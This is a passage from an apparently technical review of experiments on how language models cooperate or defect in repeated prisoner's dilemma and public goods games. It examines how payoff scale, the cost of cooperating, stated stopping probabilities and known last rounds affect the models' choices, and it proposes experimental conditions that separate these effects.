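The most likely reason for that inversion is the story in the prompt. In a criminal interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the police and thereby betrays the other suspect. Under that meaning, a model that defects is following the instruction. Han and colleagues suggest this explanation for Qwen and Grok but did not test it. If they are right, the ambiguous prompt accounts for part of the strange behavior, and the experiment would need to be repeated with a neutral story to show how these models respond to being called cooperative. A sixth model, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that Han and colleagues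 reported separately, cooperated far more under the cooperative persona at every scale, so the ambiguity does not mislead every model.

Every agent in this experiment had one of two personas, so it is unknown how much the scale would affect a model with no persona, which is the more usual condition in this field.

### Four explanations for the scale effect

Han and colleagues offer four explanations, any of which could operate alongside the others.

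The first explanation is the fixed consideration described earlier. The crime story and the persona did not grow with the penalties, so they should matter more when the penalties are small. The persona did have a larger effect at the small scales in all five models, though only barely in Claude. But a fixed consideration cannot easily explain why the effect changed sign in Claude and Gemini. Larger penalties can make its influence negligible, but they cannot make it favour the other action, at least in the first round, before the opponent has done anything.

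The second explanation concerns how models process numbers. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, and 0.06 is split up differently from 6. Payoffs below 1 are also rare in the texts from which models learn. Both facts could explain why the effect is concentrated at small scales. But a decimal point cannot be the whole cause, because at a scale of 0.25 the prompt contains 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, yet Grok cooperated in 82 per cent of decisions and the personas had their ordinary effect on Claude and Gemini.

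Particular numbers may matter for other reasons. Grok's cooperation rate was 18 points lower at a scale of 0.5 than at 0.25. At 0.5, the penalties are 0, 1, 3 and 5, the same numbers as the rewards in Axelrod's famous payoff table. Because they are penalties here, 3 is the result of mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation. The resemblance might mislead a model. This is only a guess, and it would not explain Grok's similar drop at a scale of 100, where the penalties are 0, 200, 600 and 1,000.

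The third explanation is post-training, the further training that a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text, to make it helpful and safe. Companies do this differently, which might explain why Qwen and Grok inverted the persona and the others mostly did not. But post-training alone doesn't explain why one model would behave differently at 0.1 and 0.25.

The fourth is that models have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. People often write about behaving differently when a lot of money is at stake, and a model might reproduce this pattern in response to the size of the numbers alone. People's actual responses are rather different, as described below, so the distortion would have to be large and vary from model to model.

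The experiment cannot separate these explanations because going from 6 to 0.06 makes the penalty smaller, changes how the number is written and reduces the penalty relative to everything else in the prompt. Writing 6 as 6.0 would change the notation but not the size. In a story about prison, changing a sentence from 6 months to 0.5 years would change the number but not the stakes. Removing the persona and the crime story would test the first explanation. Comparing a model before and after its post-training would test the third, although companies seldom make both versions of a commercial model available. Han and colleagues also note that they had no version of the game without numbers, in which the prompt would only rank the outcomes from best to worst.

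### How people respond to larger stakes

When payoffs are scaled up in experiments with people, the participants usually stand to win more real money and may reasonably take more care over their choices. A language model receives nothing at any scale, so the human experiments test something slightly different. The studies that Han and colleagues cite mostly found modest effects, which were clearest when the sums were large relative to participants' income and tended to go in the same direction within a given game. Several of these studies used ultimatum or dictator games, in which one person proposes or decides how to divide a sum of money, so they provide only indirect evidence about the prisoner's dilemma. The pooled data of Dal Bó and Fréchette, described above, are more relevant here and show no significant effect of scale on first-round cooperation.

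The evidence from people shows no shift as large as 64 points, and no curves that run in opposite directions for different players of the same game. The comparison is not quite even, since no laboratory pays people across a range from a hundredth of the normal sum to a thousand times as much. But the models changed most at the bottom of the range, where a person would be playing for pennies anyway.

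### Why other experiments found less

Before 2026, most work on language models treated the size of payoffs as a secondary question. Akata and colleagues replaced points with dollars or coins as one of several checks on GPT-4, and its behaviour stayed much the same. In *FAIRGAME*, the project from which Han and colleagues took their prompts, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) reported that payoffs and language both affected play. *Understanding LLM agent behaviours via game theory* (Huynh and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the payoffs in English and Vietnamese with an older set of models, and found that both payoff size and language affected which strategies the models' play resembled. None of these experiments varied payoffs by anything close to a factor of 100,000.

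Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about payoffs. They studied a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the prompt may include a similarity score, a percentage that indicates how alike the two agents are in their decisions. Without a score, eight of nine models defected essentially every time, while the older GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent.

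To explain this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues propose a modified equilibrium. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b, the similarity, and will otherwise keep its current strategy. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1 the players choose whatever is best if both do the same thing.

Suppose both players cooperate and one considers defecting. With probability b the other defects too and the payoff is P. Otherwise the payoff is T. Defecting earns bP + (1 − b)T on average, compared with R for continuing to cooperate, so it does not pay if

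b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the same expression as the equilibrium threshold for the continuation probability in a repeated game. Defecting brings T once and P from then on in the repeated game, and either T or P in the single round here, but the payoffs are weighted the same way in both. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 leaves the expression, and therefore the required similarity, unchanged.

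Kundu and colleagues varied the payoffs for five of their models and report that the models' behaviour adapted "quite predictably", in line with this theory. Their behaviour matched the theory more closely when they reasoned longer before answering. If the models followed the theory, merely rescaling the payoffs should have made little difference to their behaviour.

These findings are compatible with the results on rescaling, because the clearest violations in Han and colleagues' data occur at scales below 1. Multiplying their baseline penalties by 10 changed cooperation rates by at most 7 points, and by at most 2 points for Claude, Gemini and Qwen. An experiment that started from ordinary whole numbers and only increased them would have shown little effect in either setting.

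The experiments also differ in ways that make a scale effect harder to see in the single-round game. Kundu and colleagues sampled each decision ten times, which gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points for a model that cooperates half the time. The cooperation rate can also only rise if a model always defects without a similarity score, or only fall if it always cooperates at high similarity. Grok 4.20, by far the most scale-sensitive of the five models in the repeated game, was included in their main test but not in their payoff tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in the payoff tests of both studies, and averaged over personas it was the least scale-sensitive of the five in the repeated game.

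Neither experiment shows whether small payoffs would have a large effect with a plain prompt. The repeated game used small payoffs but also included a crime story and personas, and the payoff variants of the single-round game included a similarity score. The evidence suggests that modestly increasing payoffs from an ordinary scale will seldom change cooperation much, but that using fractional payoffs might give quite different results.

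### Making cooperation more costly

If an agent plays the same way when the relative payoffs change, its behaviour needs explaining. Pal and colleagues used the game described earlier (R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x, P = x) and raised x, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating, from 0 to 10 in steps of 1. Their prompt mentioned only "several rounds", without a known end or a continuation probability, so theory predicts that cooperation should fall as x rises but not the value of x at which it should stop.

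Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model the five situations described earlier, fifty times at every value of x. The models didn't have to reach these situations in a real game. When a situation involved a previous round, the researchers described that round in the prompt as though it had just happened: "In the previous round, you chose R, the other agent chose L," followed by the points for each.

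The table shows how often the models cooperated in two of the five situations, in per cent.

| | x = 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 92 | 100 | 80 | 56 | 10 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 16 |
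| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **After mutual defection** | | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 72 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 94 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 74 | 44 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 96 | 100 | 86 | 72 | 38 | 26 |

Only Gemini cooperated steadily less often in the first round as the cost rose within the range that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The other four cooperated in at least 96 per cent of first rounds even at x = 9, where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the expected length is at least ten rounds. Most people would not take the vague phrase "several rounds" to mean that many.

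After mutual defection, the cost affected more models' choices. GPT-4o had largely switched by x = 2 from win-stay lose-shift, which tries cooperating again, to grim trigger, which does not. Gemini moved in the same direction more gradually. GPT-5 returned to cooperation less often as x rose, both after mutual defection and after exploiting the other player. In the latter case, its cooperation rate fell from 100 per cent at x = 0 to 32 per cent at x = 5 and 22 per cent at x = 9.

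An ordinary game would have shown almost none of these changes. At every x up to 9, Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama nearly always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. Two copies of any of these models would therefore usually cooperate throughout, and the experimenter would record a cooperation rate close to 100 per cent whether cooperating meant giving up 1 point or 9. Asking about each situation directly showed that GPT-4o would cooperate after a mutual defection if that meant giving up 1 point, but not if it meant giving up 9.

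The method describes a model only by its reaction to the last round, so it misses any change in behavior that a longer record may cause. When Pal and colleagues supplied the last two rounds, under the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Claude defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that.

### A strategy that ignored the cost

At every x from 0 to 9, Claude Sonnet 4 always defected after being exploited and cooperated in all other situations, a strategy Pal and colleagues call Forgiver. At x = 10, where mutual defection gives the same payoff as mutual cooperation, Claude no longer returned to cooperation after both players had defected.

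Whether this constancy is a weakness depends on the cost. Suppose Forgiver meets an opponent that always defects. Forgiver cooperates in round 1 and is exploited, so it defects in round 2. Both have now defected, so it cooperates in round 3 and is exploited again. The opponent receives T and P in turn, an average of

(10 + x + x)/2 = 5 + x

points per round. Cooperating with Forgiver would have earned 10. Exploiting it therefore pays if x is greater than 5. At x = 9, the defector averages 14 points per round and Forgiver 4.5. Win-stay lose-shift follows the same pattern against a constant defector and so has the same weakness.

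This also explains why Pal and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, the models' strategies were partners only for x of 5 or less. A partner is a strategy that cooperates fully with a copy of itself and from which no opponent can earn more than that copy does. GPT-4o remained a partner at most values of x because grim trigger never cooperates again after an opponent defects.

Claude's rule nonetheless came first in 12 of the 15 tournaments in which Pal and colleagues calculated how the five models' strategies would score against one another. Nine of the 15 used the payoffs with x from 1 to 9. Nearly all the rule's opponents tended to cooperate, so its weakness against a constant defector seldom lowered its score. An evaluator would therefore approve of the rule based on these tournaments, but not based on a test against a defector at x = 9.

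### Irregular responses to the cost

How often Llama cooperated after being exploited did not vary regularly with the cost, x. It cooperated in 86 per cent of replies at x = 1, 26 per cent at x = 2, 60 per cent at x = 3, 10 per cent at x = 5 and 44 per cent at x = 8. It cooperated in 94 per cent at x = 10, even though cooperation has no advantage left there.

With fifty replies per situation, the difference between 26 and 60 per cent is too large to be ordinary sampling error. But all fifty replies for each situation answer the same prompt at a temperature of zero. They measure how consistently the model answers that prompt, not how its answers would vary across other prompts that describe the same incentives.

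Going from x = 2 to x = 3 changes the incentives slightly, but it also replaces the numbers 12 and 2 with 13 and 3. If models respond to the numbers themselves, as the rescaling experiment suggests, some of Llama's jumps may have nothing to do with incentives. Repeating the test at the same values of x with all payoffs multiplied by ten would help separate the two explanations. If cooperation still rose between x = 2 and x = 3, the incentives would be the more plausible cause, but if the jump vanished or moved, the numbers would be.

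### Larger benefits and payoffs given only as ranks

The equilibrium that Kundu and colleagues propose also predicts the effect of changing incentives. With the payoffs that depend on x, the required similarity is x/10, which is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player. If the cost is 5 points and the benefit rises from 10 to 20, the required similarity falls from 50 to 25 per cent. A model that uses the similarity score in this way should therefore start to cooperate at a lower score when cooperation benefits the other player more. The general finding that behaviour followed the theory implies such a shift.

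Such a test is more informative than comparing two cooperation rates at one similarity score. Most modern models in this game defect completely at low scores and cooperate completely at high ones, so the effect of changing the payoffs will be visible only in the score at which a model switches. The prediction is hard to apply to GPT-5.4 mini, which defected at every score, and to Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100.

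Kundu and colleagues also used ordinal payoffs, which give only the ranking of the outcomes. A prompt might rank defecting on a cooperator as the model's best outcome, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited. This removes any effect of the size or notation of numbers, but it also removes information required by the theory. A ranking is enough to predict defection at zero similarity and mutual cooperation at full similarity (provided that mutual cooperation also beats taking turns, which the ranking does not show). Between those extremes, the prediction depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

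A model may therefore play the ranked and numerical versions of the game differently without making an error, because it may have assumed its own payoff sizes where the ranked version gives none. The ranked version is most useful where the ranking alone determines what a self-interested player should do, as in a single round without a similarity score. If a model defects in that case when given ranks but cooperates when given fractions, the numbers have distracted it.

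### Choosing payoff levels

Changing only the scale of the payoffs can show that a model is inconsistent, but not whether it responds to the incentives, because a model that always cooperates passes every rescaling test. Changing only the incentives still puts new numbers in the table, so a shift in behavior, such as Llama's jumps, could be a response to the incentives or to the numbers. Testing both kinds of change together takes few extra conditions.

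The table below gives an example for a game with an announced continuation probability of 0.75, or four expected rounds. It covers three costs of cooperation, with the payoffs for each shown at three scales.

| x | Scale 0.01: T, R, P, S | Scale 1: T, R, P, S | Scale 100: T, R, P, S | Mutual cooperation an equilibrium? | Risk-dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12, 0.1, 0.02, 0 | 12, 10, 2, 0 | 1200, 1000, 200, 0 | Yes | Yes |
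| 7 | 0.17, 0.1, 0.07, 0 | 17, 10, 7, 0 | 1700, 1000, 700, 0 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 0.19, 0.1, 0.09, 0 | 19, 10, 9, 0 | 1900, 1000, 900, 0 | No | No |

A self-interested agent that responds to incentives should cooperate less in the lower rows and at the same rate throughout each row. If the rate varies more within rows than between them, the agent is responding more to the numbers themselves than to the game's incentives.

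At least one scale should put every payoff below 1, because Han and colleagues found the largest departures there and an experimenter who only raises the stakes would miss them. A second small scale, such as 0.1, is worth the expense for any model that reacts to the first. Grok's dips at both 0.5 and 100 show why two points are not enough to infer a trend. Extra scales cost little for small models. At list prices, the 2,000 games that Han and colleagues ran for each model cost 4 dollars for GPT-5.4 Nano and 67 dollars for Grok.

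The costs of cooperation should lie on both sides of the thresholds and some distance from them. People's behaviour changes only modestly at a threshold, and no evidence suggests that language models respond more precisely. If the sweep can include only two values of x, 2 and 9 are better than 7 and 9, because a model that behaves the same at 2 and 9 is insensitive to a very large difference.

Multiplication also leaves a zero unchanged. In every table that Han and colleagues used, the penalty for the lone defector was 0, so only the other three penalties changed with the scale. The zero may stand out more when those are in the thousands. Adding the same constant to all four payoffs changes the zero too, and in theory should still leave choices unchanged. With x = 2, adding 5 gives 17, 15, 7 and 5. Researchers have tested language models far less on addition than on multiplication, and including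 one such condition in each sweep would begin to fill that gap.

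## Changing the number of rounds and what agents know about the end

Changing the length of a game can mean changing the number of rounds, what the agents know about the end, or the chance of another round. An agent in round 3 cannot take into account that the game will stop after round 15 unless its prompt includes that information. A reinforcement learner has no such prompt and can learn the length only from its training episodes. The incentives therefore depend on what the agent knows and expects, while the actual number of rounds determines how much history builds up.

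Experiments often change both the number of rounds and what agents know about the end. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* used one setting with 50 announced rounds and another with a 5 per cent chance of the game ending after each turn. Games with the random ending last 20 rounds on average, so they are shorter as well as less predictable, and either difference could change the cooperation rate. Tirapongprasert and colleagues announced a 70 per cent chance of another round but always played thirty, so by round 20 the length of the game was good evidence against the announced probability.

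### Stating a chance that the game will end

Pal and colleagues varied only what the models were told about when the game would end. They added the sentence "After each round the interaction ends with probability" to their neutral prompt, followed by 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, which correspond to 100, 10, 5 and 2 expected rounds. The models answered the same five questions as in the cost experiment, fifty times each, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They did not play any games in this test.

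The table shows how often, in per cent, the models cooperated in three of the five situations. The "None" column gives the results for the original prompt, which mentions only "several rounds".

| | None | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 98 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
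| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **After exploiting the other player** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 54 | 86 | 84 | 78 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **After mutual defection** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
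| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 | 48 | 64 | 20 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 34 | 34 | 60 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude and Llama did not respond to changes in the probability that the game would end after each round. Gemini responded the most, and its first-round cooperation fell from 98 to 20 per cent as the expected length of the game fell from 100 rounds to 2. GPT-5 kept cooperating in the first round but became much less willing to return to cooperation when the probability rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the range where theory predicts most of the change. GPT-4o's willingness to cooperate after mutual defection rose and then fell, for no obvious reason.

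None of these four values crosses the equilibrium threshold, but a stopping probability of 0.5 reaches it. At 0.5, a player facing grim trigger expects 6 points whether it always cooperates or always defects. Mutual cooperation is still barely an equilibrium, so a model that cooperates at 0.5 is consistent with the theory. However, 0.5 is past the risk-dominance threshold, so a player who is unsure what the other will do should defect. Gemini's first-round answers fit that prediction, and the other four models' answers do not.

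Ignoring the stopping probability hurt Claude more than Llama. An opponent that always defects against Claude's strategy, Forgiver, alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point. At a stopping probability of 0.01, this opponent expects about 301 points, compared with 300 from cooperating throughout, so the weakness hardly matters. At 0.5, it expects 7.3 points instead of 6. Llama almost always used grim trigger, which no opponent can profitably exploit at any of the four stopping probabilities. Gemini and GPT-5 came closest to changing their answers as theory predicts, but they did not have equilibrium strategies at any of the four probabilities. Adjusting to the length of a game and playing well at a given length are therefore separate abilities, and a sweep that measures how models adjust provides little evidence of how well they play.

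The prompt's wording may have weakened the effect at 0.5. Pal and colleagues say the new sentence replaces "Your interaction is over several rounds", but the prompt they printed contains both. Half of all games end after one round at this probability, so a model that gave more weight to "several rounds" would expect a longer game than the probability implies.

### Wording that matters more than the probability

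Adding a sentence that stated the termination probability changed Llama's replies, but the value of the probability made no difference. With the original prompt, Llama cooperated in 98 per cent of replies after exploiting the other player. Adding the sentence reduced this to zero, even at a probability of 0.01. A probability that low implies a very long game, which should make a player more willing to restore cooperation. The same sentence raised GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection from 0 to 34 per cent. Pal and colleagues point out that in the experiments of Akata and colleagues, the older GPT-4 defected in every round when the prompt mentioned a termination probability, however small. GPT-4o continued to cooperate.

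Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared random and fixed endings by repeating a 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó with six language models in place of people: Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the random-ending games, the models were told that the probability of continuing after each round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the fixed-ending games, they were told that the game would last 1, 2 or 4 rounds, which are the expected lengths of the random-ending games. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10, which give an equilibrium threshold of 0.54 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.67. Of the three continuation probabilities, only 0.75 is above both thresholds, and the other two are below both.

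The table shows cooperation rates in per cent. The last two columns are simple averages of the published rates for each model.

| Expected rounds | Ending | People | All six models | Two Claude models | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 9 | 33 | 81 | 9 |
| 1 | Fixed | 10 | 16 | 31 | 9 |
| 2 | Random | 27 | 38 | 83 | 20 |
| 2 | Fixed | 10 | 21 | 31 | 16 |
| 4 | Random | 38 | 38 | 82 | 14 |
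| 4 | Fixed | 21 | 24 | 36 | 18 |

The two conditions with one expected round are the same game, because a continuation probability of zero means that the game ends after the first round. People treated the two versions alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt expressed the length as a probability. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about possible future rounds leads the models to cooperate even when there will be no more rounds.

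Nearly all of that difference comes from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated in every decision at a continuation probability of zero, but in 37.5 per cent of decisions when it was told there would be one round. The published percentages for these conditions imply about 32 decisions per model, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a gap this large. The average for the other four models hardly differs between random and fixed endings at any length. At a continuation probability of 0.75, the average for all six models matches human behaviour, but the rates for single models ranged from 1 to 99 per cent.

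When the continuation probability rose from zero to 0.75, cooperation among people rose from 9 to 38 per cent. The Claude models stayed at a little over 80 per cent. GPT-4o's rate rose from 31 to 48 per cent, then fell to 37. o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering, almost always defected. Claude 3.7 also reasoned at length, so reasoning alone does not explain the difference.

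These results and Llama's answers suggest that some models respond much more to how a prompt describes the future than to how likely that future is. An experimenter who compares a prompt that includes a probability with one that doesn't could mistake an effect of the wording for a response to the length of the game.

### Tournaments with long and very short games

A test of whether cooperation breaks down in short games needs to include games that are clearly too short to sustain it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models and ten programmed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most tournaments used a termination probability of 10 or 25 per cent, but one used 75 per cent, which gives a continuation probability of 0.25, well below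 both thresholds. The prompt for every move included the termination probability.

Each standard tournament began with 24 agents, two of each kind, and had five phases. Every agent played a match against each of the others in every phase, making 276 matches per phase. Kinds that scored above average received more copies in the next phase, and unsuccessful kinds could disappear. A match could last at most 30 rounds, but fewer than one in twenty would reach that limit even at the lowest termination probability.

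Payne and Alloui-Cros report that the models played differently at different termination probabilities. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions and exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, stayed cooperative, which hurt them badly in hostile populations. The differences between termination probabilities are hard to attribute to the length of the game alone, because they ran each combination of models and termination probability once, and the mix of opponents changed from phase to phase as some strategies multiplied. A model might defect more in one tournament because the matches were short or because defectors had taken over the population.

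The models also explained each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros take the nearly 32,000 explanations as evidence that the models reasoned about the length of the game. But a model can mention the length and still misjudge it, as one of their examples shows. When the game had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected because the game might soon end and because the opponent had defected twice. The opponent was generous tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move but forgives one defection in ten. Against it, a player who has just defected can expect about 9 points from cooperating for the rest of the match and about 6 from continuing to defect. Gemini didn't know the opponent's rule, but a 25 per cent chance of ending was not in itself a good reason to defect.

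Random endings also make overall cooperation rates misleading. If the stopping probability is w, games last 1/w rounds on average, and each has one first round, so the share of decisions made in first rounds is w. Against always defect, tit-for-tat cooperates only in the first round. Its cooperation rate is therefore 10 per cent when the stopping probability is 0.1 and 75 per cent when it is 0.75. First-round cooperation doesn't have this problem and is the better measure for comparing games of different expected lengths.

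### What models do in an announced last round

Pal and colleagues ran two versions of the ten-round game, one described to the agents as lasting "10 rounds" and the other as lasting "at least 10 rounds". Both stopped after round 10, so the only difference was whether the agents knew when the game would end. Each version had 15 pairings of models.

When the models were told that a game would last "at least 10 rounds", they all cooperated in every round. When they were told it would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, but never earlier. The other four models still cooperated in every round, although defecting in round 10 would have earned them more whatever the opponent did.

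This change is barely visible in the average cooperation rate. GPT-5's rate fell from 100 to 90 per cent, and the rate for all 300 decisions fell from 100 to 98 per cent. An experimenter who reported only the average might conclude that announcing the end had no effect.

Backward induction predicts defection in every round, but GPT-5's strategy of cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting was the better choice against these opponents. It earned 32 points, while defecting throughout would have earned 14 against an opponent using grim trigger. When GPT-5 played its own copy, both defected in round 10 and earned 28 points each instead of 30. A player needs to defect earlier only if it expects the other player to do so, and only GPT-5's copy gave it a reason to expect this.

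Affonso reports much larger differences between models in the last round. The prompts in the main ten-round games gave the current round number and the total. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round, but cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9 per cent, stayed above 54 per cent through round 9 and fell to zero in round 10. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in fewer than 3 per cent of decisions in every round.

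Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for the Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake, but also allows that they may not apply backward induction. Claude Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation rate of 57 per cent may also be ordinary reciprocity by a model that took no account of the end. The most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed programs. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after an opponent defected. At these rates, it would cooperate 57 per cent of the time in the last round if 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. That share is plausible, since seven of the thirteen programs for the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate with a partner that has never defected. Testing this explanation would require the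 model's last-round cooperation rate against only those opponents that had cooperated in round 9.

Gemini 3 Pro's result is easier to interpret because the model defected in the last round even against programs that had cooperated throughout. Affonso compares this to the reputation-building described by Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a reciprocating one until near the end. In their reasoning, the Gemini 3 models often wrote "trust" and "reputation" up to round 9 and "defect" in round 10. But the fixed programs they played against have no beliefs about the other player's reputation, and a simple rule of cooperating with cooperators until the last round would produce the same moves.

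Several features of the study limit these comparisons. The advanced models played each combination of game and opponent only once, and the model with the fewest cooperation games played 56. With that many games, Claude's 57 per cent would have a standard error of about 7 points, and Gemini's zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent, but the difference between the two models is far larger than these margins. The last-round figures also combine the prisoner's dilemma with other ten-round games, including one about sharing a limited resource, in which a self-interested player would not necessarily take as much as possible. Affonso did not run the registered robustness conditions at scale. Since the main prompts always announced the end, the study cannot show how the same models would have played round 10 without knowing it was the last.

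### How people behave near a known end

People usually cooperate less as a known end approaches. Affonso, citing earlier experiments, puts human cooperation in the last round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at 10 to 20 per cent. This is between the rates of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but the people played against other people, who were also likely to defect near the end, while Claude played against programs, many of which would have kept cooperating.

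GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resemble the experienced participants that Embrey and colleagues studied, except that those people switched to defection earlier as they played more games. Pal and colleagues started every game with an empty record, as did Affonso, so their models could not learn to do this. An experimenter could let models learn by including the records of earlier games in the prompt. If models learn as people do, defection should then spread from round 10 to rounds 9 and 8.

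Teo (2026), in the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for an end effect in the public goods game using one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. People in the original experiment contributed about half their tokens at first and gradually less, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

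Teo then compared prompts that gave a fixed number of rounds, a chance of continuing, or no information about the length. The models contributed more with a chance of continuing than with a fixed number of rounds. However, they did not contribute less in the last round, even in a version that explicitly identified it. Teo concludes that the models recognise the type of game and recall a typical way of playing it, rather than working out what to do from the number of rounds left. This would also explain why Claude 3.5 cooperated so much more when Zheng and colleagues described a single round as having a continuation probability of zero.

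The level-k theory in Teo's title classifies players by how many steps they reason about others. A level-0 player does not reason strategically, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. Limited reasoning depth alone cannot explain why contributions did not fall in the last round. A token in the pot returns only 0.4 tokens to its contributor whatever the others do, so a self-interested player can see that keeping it earns more without thinking about anyone else. Teo's idea of a recalled way of playing fits better, but only for some models, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro clearly responded to the last round.

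### A 15-round limit that the players did not know

The same moves can look irrational or sensible depending on what the players knew. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found this in their own study, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, which included a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In that game, the models could also exchange messages and make promises.

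The first version of the paper described a game that lasted a random number of rounds between 7 and 15, in which the players knew the upper limit. With a known upper limit, backward induction predicts defection throughout, so the paper treated the models' cooperation as a departure from equilibrium. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the program and the records, they found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds and that the prompt gave the current round number but nothing about when the game would end.

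Backward induction requires players to know of a last round. When the end is unknown, players can cooperate in equilibrium if they think another round is likely enough. The models cooperated in about 89 to 95 per cent of valid decisions, and they kept cooperating through round 15. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now report this as a finding about behaviour rather than a failure to reason backwards. The lack of a drop in round 15 does not show that the models ignore endings, because they could not have known it was the last round.

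The corrected paper still uses some information that the players lacked. To estimate how strongly the models respond to payoffs, Pechon-Elkins and Chun fit a formula that includes the number of rounds remaining. They present it as a fixed heuristic with constants they chose, not as a measure of rationality. But the formula assumes that players care less and less about the future over the last ten rounds, and nothing in the prompt would cause that.

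An experimenter can prevent this mistake by writing the prediction next to the exact prompt the agents will read, rather than next to a description of the program. Publishing the prompt also lets readers check which prediction applies. Pal and colleagues printed theirs, so readers can check this against its sentence about "several rounds".

### Length conditions and their wording

Four conditions are enough to separate the effects of having future rounds, knowing when the game ends, and the probability of another round. The table lists these conditions for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its sentences come from Pal and colleagues' prompts, except for one new value for the stopping probability.

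| Condition | Sentence in the prompt | When the program stops | Prediction for self-interested players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | "There is no further interaction with the other agent." | After round 1 | Defection |
| Known end | "The interaction lasts 10 rounds." | After round 10 | Defection in round 10 and, by backward induction, in every round |
| Long random game | "After each round the interaction ends with probability 0.1." | At random | Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and is risk-dominant |
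| Short random game | "After each round the interaction ends with probability 0.8." | At random | Defection |

The game with a known end and the long random game both last ten rounds on average, so comparing them isolates the effect of knowing the end. The two random games use the same sentence with a different number, so the sentence's presence cannot explain a difference in first-round cooperation between them. The one-round condition shows how much an agent cooperates when there are no later rounds to consider.

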